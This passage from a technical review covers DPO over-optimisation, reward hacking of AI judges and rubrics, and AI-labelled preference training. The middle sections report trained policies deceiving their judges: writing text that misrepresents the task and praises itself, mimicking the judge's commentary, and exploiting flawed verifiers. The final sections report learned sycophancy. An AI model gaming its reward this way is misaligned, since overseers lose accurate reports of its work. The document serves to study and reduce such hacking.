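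This decline came much later than the one Rafailov and colleagues saw, which began within a single pass. Repeating the same pairs also encourages ordinary memorisation, so a developer who trains for only one pass might avoid most of it. Quality has also risen and then fallen in newer and larger models, but the point at which it peaks varies too much between experiments to give a general rule. All of these studies measured quality with a model, so they don't show how people would have rated the decline.

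### What the remedies assume

Stopping early is the simplest remedy, but the developer has to know when quality peaks. Barla and colleagues tried stopping DPO when its loss on held-out pairs was lowest, and this produced a worse model than the best one available. Higher loss often went with a higher win rate. They conclude that early stopping is not an option because developers can't monitor answer quality during training. This conclusion is too strong, since they measured win rates after every pass and a developer could do the same. The stopping point would then depend on the AI judge.

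Shi, Land and colleagues propose two warning signs that need no judge. Both are based on the ten most likely word pieces at each step of the model's writing. As DPO makes the preferred answers less likely, probability usually spreads more evenly over these ten pieces. The first sign is that this spread starts to narrow again, which means that the model is coming to favour words other than those in the preferred answers. The second is a fall in the total probability of the ten pieces, which means that the model is choosing unlikely words more often. Both signs predicted falling quality in their experiments. They detect a model whose writing is becoming disordered, but would probably miss one that fluently writes the wrong kind of answer.

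Another approach is to use a stronger penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that over-optimisation happens partly because current methods make poor use of their data, and that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent it. The paper proposes adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio $z = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ itself, not just its logarithm. In the DPO loss, this means replacing $\ln z$ with $z + \ln z$.

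The effect is large. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the labels imply that one answer's reward is 0.69 higher than that of another whose probability hasn't changed. DPO makes the better answer 1,000 times as likely as before, while the new method makes it only about 6 times as likely. The change also penalises moving probability away from both answers in a pair. If their ratios fall from 2 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.1, DPO's reward gap stays at $0.69\beta$, so its loss doesn't change. With the new formula, the gap shrinks from $1.69\beta$ to $0.79\beta$, and the loss rises.

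The method comes with a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover the policy a developer hopes to match. One measure of this is

$$C = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution that the answers in the pairs came from. Suppose a good policy names Ramaphosa 90% of the time. If 45% of the answers in the data name him, $C$ is about 1.8. If only 1% do, $C$ is 81, and the guarantee requires about 45 times as many labels. DPO's guarantee depends on the largest value of $C$ for any policy it could produce, including policies that nobody would want. That value can be enormous.

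Like DPO's derivation, the chi-squared guarantee assumes that the pairs came from the reference model. UltraFeedback breaks this assumption because its answers came from GPT-4 and many other models. Barla and colleagues use a simulation with three answers to show how such a mismatch can lead to a worse choice. The best answer made up 93% of the data, but the reference model almost never gave it. The chi-squared method treated the best answer as too uncertain and chose a worse one, although the data contained plenty of evidence for the best answer.

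Their method, PEPO, avoids this assumption. It splits the preference pairs into two or more groups and trains a separate DPO policy on each. To generate text, it gives each possible next word the lowest probability that any policy assigns it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If two policies give a word 40% and a third gives it 2%, the word gets 2% before rescaling. Words that only one policy favours by accident therefore rarely appear.

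The table shows how often each method, after its best pass, beat the starting model. "DPO with imitation" adds a loss term that keeps the dataset's answers likely.

| Method | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1% | 87.2% |
| Chi-squared penalty | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| DPO with imitation | 69.7% | 72.4% |

PEPO's win rate also levelled off during training, while DPO's fell. However, Barla and colleagues prove their guarantee only for a finite list of prompts and answers, with no parameters shared between them. PEPO also has to run several policies to generate each answer.

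These penalties make a policy less likely to give answers that the data cover poorly, which helps against errors of extrapolation, but they don't correct the labels. If raters consistently prefer long answers, every group of pairs contains that preference, all of PEPO's policies learn it, and taking the lowest probability across them does not remove it.

More preference data can reduce over-optimisation. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025) tested this on models that generate movements instead of text. With little preference data, training moved the policy away from the reference model and made it worse. With more data, the policy performed better at the same KL divergence, but performance still eventually fell as the policy moved further from the reference model.

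Fresh pairs help more because they cover answers the policy has recently started to write. If the policy has drifted towards naming Zuma, new comparisons will include that answer, and the labels can correct it. For RLHF, Gao and colleagues predict an extra gain of $b\,d \ln k$ if a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. In the earlier example, using two rounds to reach $d = 4.5$ would raise the gain from 1.8 to 3.0. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round.

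*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites earlier experiments with direct methods in which training on fresh answers gave better quality for the same KL divergence, although the policies still over-optimised eventually.

Fresh pairs also need labels. People can provide these, but that gives up much of the saving in work that made DPO attractive. A reward model fitted to the original pairs takes less work, but it brings back the errors that reinforcement learning exploits. An AI judge can label new answers without being fitted to those pairs, but the policy can then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

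## Reward hacking when the reward comes from an AI judge

An AI judge that scores answers during training is usually a fixed model. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge wrongly accepts some kind of bad answer, the policy generates more answers of that kind and gets more reward for them in the next round, because nothing in this loop corrects the judge.

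A judge can be right about most answers and still be a bad source of reward. Suppose its only mistake is to accept one type of fluent but wrong answer, which makes up 2% of what the policy writes before training. Long training with a weak KL penalty leaves almost only accepted answers, and if these all score the same, they stay in the same proportions to one another.

| | Correct | Fluent but wrong | Other wrong answers | Correct after training |
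|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 90% | 2% | 8% | 98% |
| Hard question | 1% | 2% | 97% | 33% |

On the hard question, the same judge grades 98% of answers correctly before training but only 33% afterwards. The policy still improves in this example, but real policies can get worse, because a style that earns reward on hard questions can spread to questions the policy used to answer correctly.

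### More accepted answers, but not more correct ones

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran this loop on grade-school maths problems, where a program can check the answers. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The judge's prompt included the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. Wang did not use a KL penalty.

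Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, running each two to four times. The judge accepted more answers after training in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded this. Average accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, and it fell under weaker judges. The table shows results for the smaller policy. "Ranking skill" is how often the judge initially scored a correct answer above a wrong one, where 50% is chance.

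| Judge | Ranking skill | Policy's accuracy, start → step 150 | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 89% | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84% | 33% → 30% | 28% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 84% | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 83% | 33% → 21% | 27% → 89% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 76% | 33% → 11% | 45% → 91% |
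| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 76% | 33% → 2% | 43% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 74% | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |

The mistakes the judge accepted looked like ordinary work. In one problem, the policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

Flat accuracy could also mean that the training recipe was too weak to teach anything. To check this, Wang repeated the recipe with a reward for correct answers in place of the judge. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its flat accuracy under the judge was due to the judge. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, so its flat accuracy under the best judge is weak evidence about judges. Its steep falls under the weak judges are stronger evidence, because its accuracy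 hardly changed when training rewarded correct answers.

A developer watching the accuracy of the training answers might have missed all this, because it rose early on in 11 of the 12 combinations, in one case from 23% to 47%. In the four combinations that Wang checked, most of the rise came from the policy sampling its most likely answer more consistently, even though that answer was right no more often than before.

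### Judges that reason before they score

Judges that write out their reasoning are usually more accurate, so they might also be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general instructions whose answers no program can check. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Plain judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, gave only a score, while reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, also learned to imitate the gold standard's reasoning before scoring. The researchers then trained three different policies against each judge with GRPO.

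Every policy trained against a plain judge eventually hacked it. The training judge's scores approached the maximum while the gold standard's scores fell. With larger plain judges, the gold standard's scores peaked higher and fell later.

Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also scored well with the gold standard, and their scores rose sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues read the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and found that it had learned to deceive both its training judge and the gold standard. It had stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote text that misrepresented the task and praised its own response. The gold standard accepted these answers even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The policy also did well on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, so the deception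 was not specific to the model that had supplied the training scores.

A judge's agreement with the gold standard did not predict these outcomes. A non-reasoning judge given a written rubric for each prompt agreed with the gold standard slightly more than the best reasoning judge (0.897 against 0.893, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet policies trained against it were visibly hacking it by the end. Policies also visibly hacked reasoning judges that had not imitated the gold standard's reasoning. One possible explanation is that the small judges that did imitate it also learned its errors, so a policy that exploited a small judge's errors also exploited the gold standard's.

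### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A judge may have many flaws, and training exploits only some of them. According to Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the one that a policy exploits first depends on how often the policy already produces it as well as on how often the judge accepts it. They multiply the two to get a flaw's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

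Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $p$ is the share of the policy's answers that have the flaw, and $f$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A flaw that appears in 1% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. Training should therefore reinforce the first flaw more, although the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

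Lyu and colleagues studied 14 crude flaws, such as an answer that consists of a single symbol or merely asserts that it is correct. The judges compared each answer with a reference answer to a maths problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never produced these flaws unprompted (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data in controlled amounts. A flaw took hold in 12 of the 36 main training runs, which used seven judges, and the first flaw to take hold was always the one with the highest exposure. Predicting from the judge's acceptance rate alone gave the right flaw in 6 of those 12 runs, and predicting from the policy's own tendency alone gave it in 2. The researchers also recorded predictions before six further runs with only two flaws each, and all were correct.

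Two verifiers from this study again show that average accuracy can be misleading. One was 98% accurate on ordinary answers and the other 93%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate verifier in all three runs but the other in only one, because the more accurate verifier accepted the crude flaws far more often.

The policies exploited flaws only on hard problems, which they had initially solved once or twice in eight tries. GRPO helps explain why. It rescales rewards within each group, so in a group of eight where the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers, an accepted answer gets a weight of

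$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is 1.9 when $q$ is 20% and 0.7 when $q$ is 64%, so a worthless answer that the judge accepts changes the policy much more when most of the other answers fail.

The method ranks only flaws that someone has already thought of. Without the added examples, no flaw became established within 300 steps. The method also can't predict what happens later, since a flaw that the judge accepts more readily sometimes overtook the first one to become established. An audit of these 14 patterns would also miss a fluent solution with one wrong sum, the kind of error Wang's policies learned to produce.

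### Adding a critic

A judge may notice more mistakes if another model points them out. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style maths problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the fixed judge. In the ordinary setup, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the policy's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate setup, the same policy also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the vote and received a reward of $1-r$, where $r$ was the reward for the solution.

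| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward for correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap to training on correct answers, but its more useful effect was to keep accuracy near its peak as training continued. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after the peak while reward kept rising. The policy learned to add commentary disguised as the judge's own, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Keeping accuracy stable matters most where nobody can check the answers, because a developer would not know when to stop training.

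Some of this stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch trained the solver. But slower training doesn't readily explain the higher peak or why the solver did not develop the same tricks late in training.

A critic can also hack the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, critics won almost every debate by writing at length, and Kenton and colleagues expect this to happen unless developers restrict the players. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented it but left little room to explain a subtle error. One version of the prompt included an instruction to confirm solutions that were correct, but the critic was rewarded only for defeating the solver and learned to attack correct solutions anyway.

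### Does the gap between policy and judge matter?

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". If so, the danger grows whenever developers use an older model to judge a new one during training. Alternatively, reward hacking may depend on the judge's quality but not on how the judge compares with the policy.

Their evidence can't distinguish between these accounts. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the policy hacked it sooner. But this made the judge worse in absolute terms as well as relative to the policy, so both accounts predict the result.

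Wang designed the 12 combinations to tell these accounts apart. In one pair, a 3-billion-parameter judge scored the 0.5-billion policy, and a 7-billion judge scored the 1.5-billion policy. The first judge was 6.3 times the size of its policy and the second was 4.9 times, so the gap account predicts that the first judge's error rate on wrong answers should rise no faster than the second's. Instead, it got halfway from its starting value to 100% in about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger judge. Results from a second pair also went against the gap account.

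Across all 12 combinations, better ranking skill was associated with shallower hacking (a correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the capability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could be zero. But the difference between the two correlations could also be zero, and neither ranking skill nor the capability gap was clearly correlated with the speed of hacking. Wang concludes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the accounts formally.

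The study also provides little evidence about the case that worries Kenton and colleagues. Only one of its judges was smaller than the policy, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did. Testing a fixed judge with policies ranging from much weaker to much stronger would settle the question. Wang's comparison of two policies is a small step towards this, but the results are mixed. Under the 3-billion-parameter judge, for example, hacking began later with the larger policy, which is the opposite of what the gap account predicts.

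Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, points to another factor, which is how often the policy is wrong. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's acceptance rate then exceeds the policy's accuracy by

$$(1-a)f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a$$

If a policy is right 90% of the time, the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by at most 10 points. Zhou used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both policy and judge, trained the policy with DPO on the judge's verdicts, and varied the policy's accuracy by suppressing or allowing its reasoning. With reasoning suppressed, accuracy stayed near 20% while the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%. With reasoning allowed, accuracy started at 84% and acceptance exceeded accuracy by only about 9 points, though that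 result comes from a single run.

This agrees with the finding by Lyu and colleagues that policies exploited judges only on hard problems. It also suggests that a stronger policy is safer on the same tasks. But developers tend to move on to harder tasks as their models improve, and the models can again make errors on those tasks.

The evidence so far shows that the judge's quality matters, but not that the gap between judge and policy has an additional effect. Quality here must mean accuracy on the wrong answers that training produces. Size is a rough guide to this accuracy within a model family, but not across families. With the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting between 47% and 89% of wrong answers.

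### Hacking a rubric

A rubric splits the judge's decision into smaller ones, and each can go wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish a judge that misapplies the rubric from a rubric that leaves something out. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models checked the results.

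To measure misapplication, the researchers calculated the share of rubric items newly marked as met by the training judge since the previous checkpoint that all three checkers rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, but the weaker judge made about seven times as many.

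A stronger judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. After a policy was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three checkers preferred it to the original model on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong.

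That comparison used no human raters, and some recent AI judges give long answers lower scores, so the preference for the original model may be exaggerated. The decline in rated accuracy is better supported, because the answers also contained more incorrect claims.

Adding up item scores also makes reward hacking possible, since *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that easy items can make up for a missed essential one. Under the earlier rubric for the South African question, an answer that names nobody and recommends checking the news misses the most important item but still scores $(0.9 + 0.3)/2.2 \approx 0.55$. One solution is to group items and give credit only if an answer meets every item in the group.

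Other proposals change the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of items at each training step, so the list keeps changing during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies how such hacking begins by planting known biases in a judge and observing when the policy starts to exploit them.

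### Which remedies work

The KL penalty has had mixed results. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their largest plain judge, and the policy hacked the judge at all four. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that a penalty prevented a collapse on grade-school maths, though their own method worked better. Their judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, was given the correct answer and scored solutions from 1 to 5.

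| Training | Accuracy, 0.5 billion parameters | Accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Program that checks answers, gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Gradient regularisation starts from the idea that hacked rewards often sit on narrow peaks, where a slight change to the policy would lose much of the reward. It therefore penalises steepness. If $J$ is the policy's average reward, training maximises

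$$J - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

where $\nabla J$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to the policy's parameters and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the KL penalty, this lets the policy move far from the reference model as long as it avoids steep regions. It also costs little, because generating answers takes much longer than the extra gradient calculation.

The method targets errors that form narrow peaks in the reward. In these experiments, the policy trained without the penalty hacked the judge with odd formatting, such as piles of brackets, which is consistent with a narrow peak. If a judge approves of any confident answer, the error is broad and flat, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could steer the policy towards it.

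Using several judges gives only limited protection against reward hacking. Zhou showed the policy's wrong answers to judges from three model families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. After the policy had trained against its own judge, this panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When the policy trained against the panel instead, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge that had played no part in training also accepted many more of them. The policy had learned to produce answers that were plausible in general, rather than exploiting the quirks of one model.

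Making the judge commit to its own answer was far more effective. The judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers in Zhou's sample when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own final answer before using the policy's. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of the problems when working alone, so this could happen at most about 7% of the time. In a separate test, Zhou used the judge's independent answers as the training reward, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

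That remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be matched, and an essay has no single correct version. On programming tasks, committing to a solution first helped judges with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion worse, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. On the maths problems, the better reward did not raise the policy's accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues also report some failures. Asking the judge to compare two solutions led to faster hacking than asking it about one. Making the policy write its solutions in numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and using a critic that did not train alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic.

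Stopping early is still an option if there is a way to tell when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that uses only the policy. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, the probabilities were closest within 100 training steps of the peak in the three checkers' scores. The measure can't detect an incomplete rubric, because a policy may learn a bad rubric just as well as a good one.

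### Compared with a reward model fitted to human labels

Reinforcement learning amplifies the mistakes in both kinds of reward, and in both cases larger scoring models tend to resist reward hacking for longer.

However, a judge's errors are harder to remove. More labels reduce some of a reward model's errors, whereas a judge's feedback inherits its blind spots. These can also be harder to detect. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the plain judges learned to predict scores from labelled examples, much like ordinary reward models, and a stronger judge detected when policies hacked them. But policies trained with the reasoning judges produced answers that the stronger judge also accepted. A prompted judge reads the answer as text and follows written instructions, so a policy can also learn to write text that the judge mistakes for part of its instructions.

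An AI judge also has some advantages over a standard reward model, which only outputs a number. The judge can solve the problem itself, consult a reference answer or consider a critic's arguments. A developer who finds an exploit can also rewrite the judge's instructions, although this did not help in Liu and colleagues' study.

These experiments don't show whether a fitted reward model or an AI judge is riskier overall, because none of them compares the two on the same task with people checking the results. Ackermann and colleagues come closest, since they tested both. With no penalty, training against a fitted reward model barely changed the win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy (from 20.6% to 21.7%), while training against a judge cut the accuracy of a policy of the same size from 37.5% to 1.9%. But the first test used general instructions and kept the best checkpoint, and the second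 used maths, so the difference may have little to do with the kind of reward. The preference labels in the first test also came from GPT-4.1 Nano, not from people.

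## Training that combines AI labels with DPO, over one round or many

In single-round training, the developer has an AI judge label a fixed set of answer pairs and then runs DPO on them. Because the labeling is finished before training starts, the policy can't search for answers that the judge wrongly prefers. Hugging Face's Zephyr popularized this method in 2023. Its developers used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored answers from many models, and paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one.

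The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) scaled up the recipe in 2024 with Tülu 3. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tülu 3 used 271,000 prompts, answers from strong models such as Qwen 2.5 72B, and GPT-4o scores that cost about $10,000. Ai2 followed DPO with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the same stages transferred easily to another family of Ai2 models.

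### Who or what made each label in Olmo 3

Ai2 documented its next model family in unusual detail and released the training data. The table covers Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for everyday chat, as described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

| Stage | Who wrote the answers | What decided which answer was better |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 2.2 million prompts | Mostly AI models, including GPT-4.1 | No comparison |
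| DPO, 125,000 pairs | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | A rule: the larger model's answer wins |
| DPO, 125,000 pairs | A pool of 23 open models | GPT-4.1 |
| DPO, 10,000 longer conversations | GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, or the two Qwen models | A rule: the stronger model's answer wins |
| Reinforcement learning, 172,000 prompts | Olmo 3 itself | Programs for maths, code and exact instructions; Qwen3 32B for chat |

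No person labelled any of the 260,000 preference pairs. For slightly more than half, the rule determined the label in advance, so no AI judge compared the answers.

People still influenced the model in other ways. They wrote many of the prompts, such as those from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4.1 and the Qwen models had probably learned from human preferences. The developers also chose between trained versions partly by trying them out, which they call a vibe test.

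These trials had the most influence on how the developers handled answer length. In a fifth of the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, and the size rule produced a similar gap. The developers therefore dropped chat pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens. This lowered the model's maths scores after DPO, but the few developers who tried it almost always preferred the shorter answers, and they put that preference ahead of the AI labels. The model also ended up better after reinforcement learning.

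Outsiders know much less about the leading commercial models. Lambert writes in his textbook on RLHF that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of human preference data for models. Companies still pay for human comparisons. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000 and says that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. Olmo 3 shows that a good model can be trained without new human comparisons, but it may not be typical.

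### Learning from two weak answers

The size rule comes from Geng and colleagues, who call the method delta learning. They argue that training on a pair of answers can improve a model that already writes better answers than both, as long as one answer in the pair is reliably better than the other.

The first test used bold headings, which are easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 per answer. After fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs cut the number to 1.1, and using pairs with equal numbers of headings left the original number almost unchanged. The model had learned from DPO whether to write more or fewer headings, but not how many to write.

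In the main experiment, which used real tasks, Geng and colleagues started with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model as it was before DPO. They trained it to prefer answers by Qwen 2.5 3B, which was about as good as the model itself, to answers by the 1.5B version. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's own preference data, which used answers from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0.

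GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of these pairs. Replacing the rule's labels with GPT-4o's changed the average only slightly, to 62.9. So if the rule is wrong about a fifth of the time, those errors did little harm.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the cosine of its angle to the correct direction. Training towards the better teacher's labels and away from the worse teacher's moves the student along the difference between them. With cosines $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher, $\alpha_r$ for the worse one and $\alpha_0$ for the student, a suitable amount of training helps if

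$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)\sqrt{1-\alpha_0^2} \;>\; \alpha_0\, e$$

where $e$ measures how much more the better teacher leans towards the student's own mistakes than the worse one does. Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 60% and 53%, which corresponds to cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The left side is 0.12, so training helps if $e$ is below 0.15. In many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, and $e$ is close to zero. But language models learn from similar text, so their errors are not unrelated. A fault that the student shares with the larger teacher, and that the smaller teacher lacks, would make $e$ large.

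The method also has limits in practice. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the score gap between the two answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training the student to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. Both answers in these pairs were much better than the student's own, and DPO made both less likely.

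### Contrast against the judge's taste

Ettinger and colleagues compared several kinds of preference data on an early 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. They averaged scores over nine benchmarks, of which only AlpacaEval 2 uses an AI judge to rate open-ended answers.

| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| Data made for OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 35.2 |
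| Newer judge and newer answer writers | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models always among the writers | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Size rule only | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| Size rule and GPT-4.1 labels together | 60.4 | 49.8 |

A newer judge and better answers brought no overall gain until the developers deliberately made the rejected answers worse. After that change, training worked just as well without a judge. This is good evidence that, for skills with checkable answers, the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair matters more than the judge's preferences.

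It is weaker evidence about style, because on AlpacaEval 2 the newer judge and writers added 12 points before anyone increased the contrast. The averages also overstate the case for combining the two sources, since more than two thirds of the final 2.8-point gain comes from one reasoning benchmark, BigBench Hard.

A plain preference label doesn't show how much better the preferred response is. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds the judge's estimate of this gap to the DPO loss, and its best method beat ordinary DPO on average across three starting models. Adding the estimate also increases the judge's influence, since the judge's scores now affect how far the policy moves as well as in which direction.

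### What else the contrast teaches

Under the size rule, a label only records which model wrote the answer. Suppose model $C$ writes every preferred answer and model $R$ every rejected one, with probabilities $p_C$ and $p_R$. Given two answers, Bayes' rule says how likely it is that $y_1$ is the one from $C$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

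This is the Bradley–Terry model, with $\ln(p_C/p_R)$ as the score. Training therefore rewards anything the larger model does more often than the smaller one, whether or not it improves the answer.

Sycophancy is one of these things. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all of them answered correctly. They then objected in 11 ways, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that a textbook disagreed, and counted how often each model switched to a wrong answer. Qwen3 32B switched 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B.

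| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12% |
| DPO on the full preference data | 32% |
| DPO on the size-rule pairs only | 35% |
| DPO on the size-rule pairs, with labels reversed | 0.6% |

The rate stayed about the same during the reinforcement learning that followed. Blank and colleagues also trained students on 15 other pairings of teachers, and the log-ratio of the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

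Reading the pairs would not lead anyone to expect this effect. Very few contain a user who objects to an answer. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time, so the labels appear to favour accuracy. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not reduce the effect, and 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect.

Several of the objections in the test include an order for the model to correct itself, so the student may have partly learned to obey orders. Blank and colleagues trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they did not measure whether the trained model also became more likely to accept valid corrections. But reversing the labels is a strong control, because it changed only which answer counted as better.

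### When each round builds on the last

Olmo 3 went through only one round of DPO. Other developers repeat DPO with new pairs that the current policy generates and an AI judge labels. In the usual version, as Kim and colleagues describe it, the policy from each round becomes the reference model for the next.

This lets a small bias build up. Let $r$ be the score implied by the judge's labels, including its bias. If every round reaches DPO's optimum, it multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling. After $T$ rounds with the same judge,

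$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

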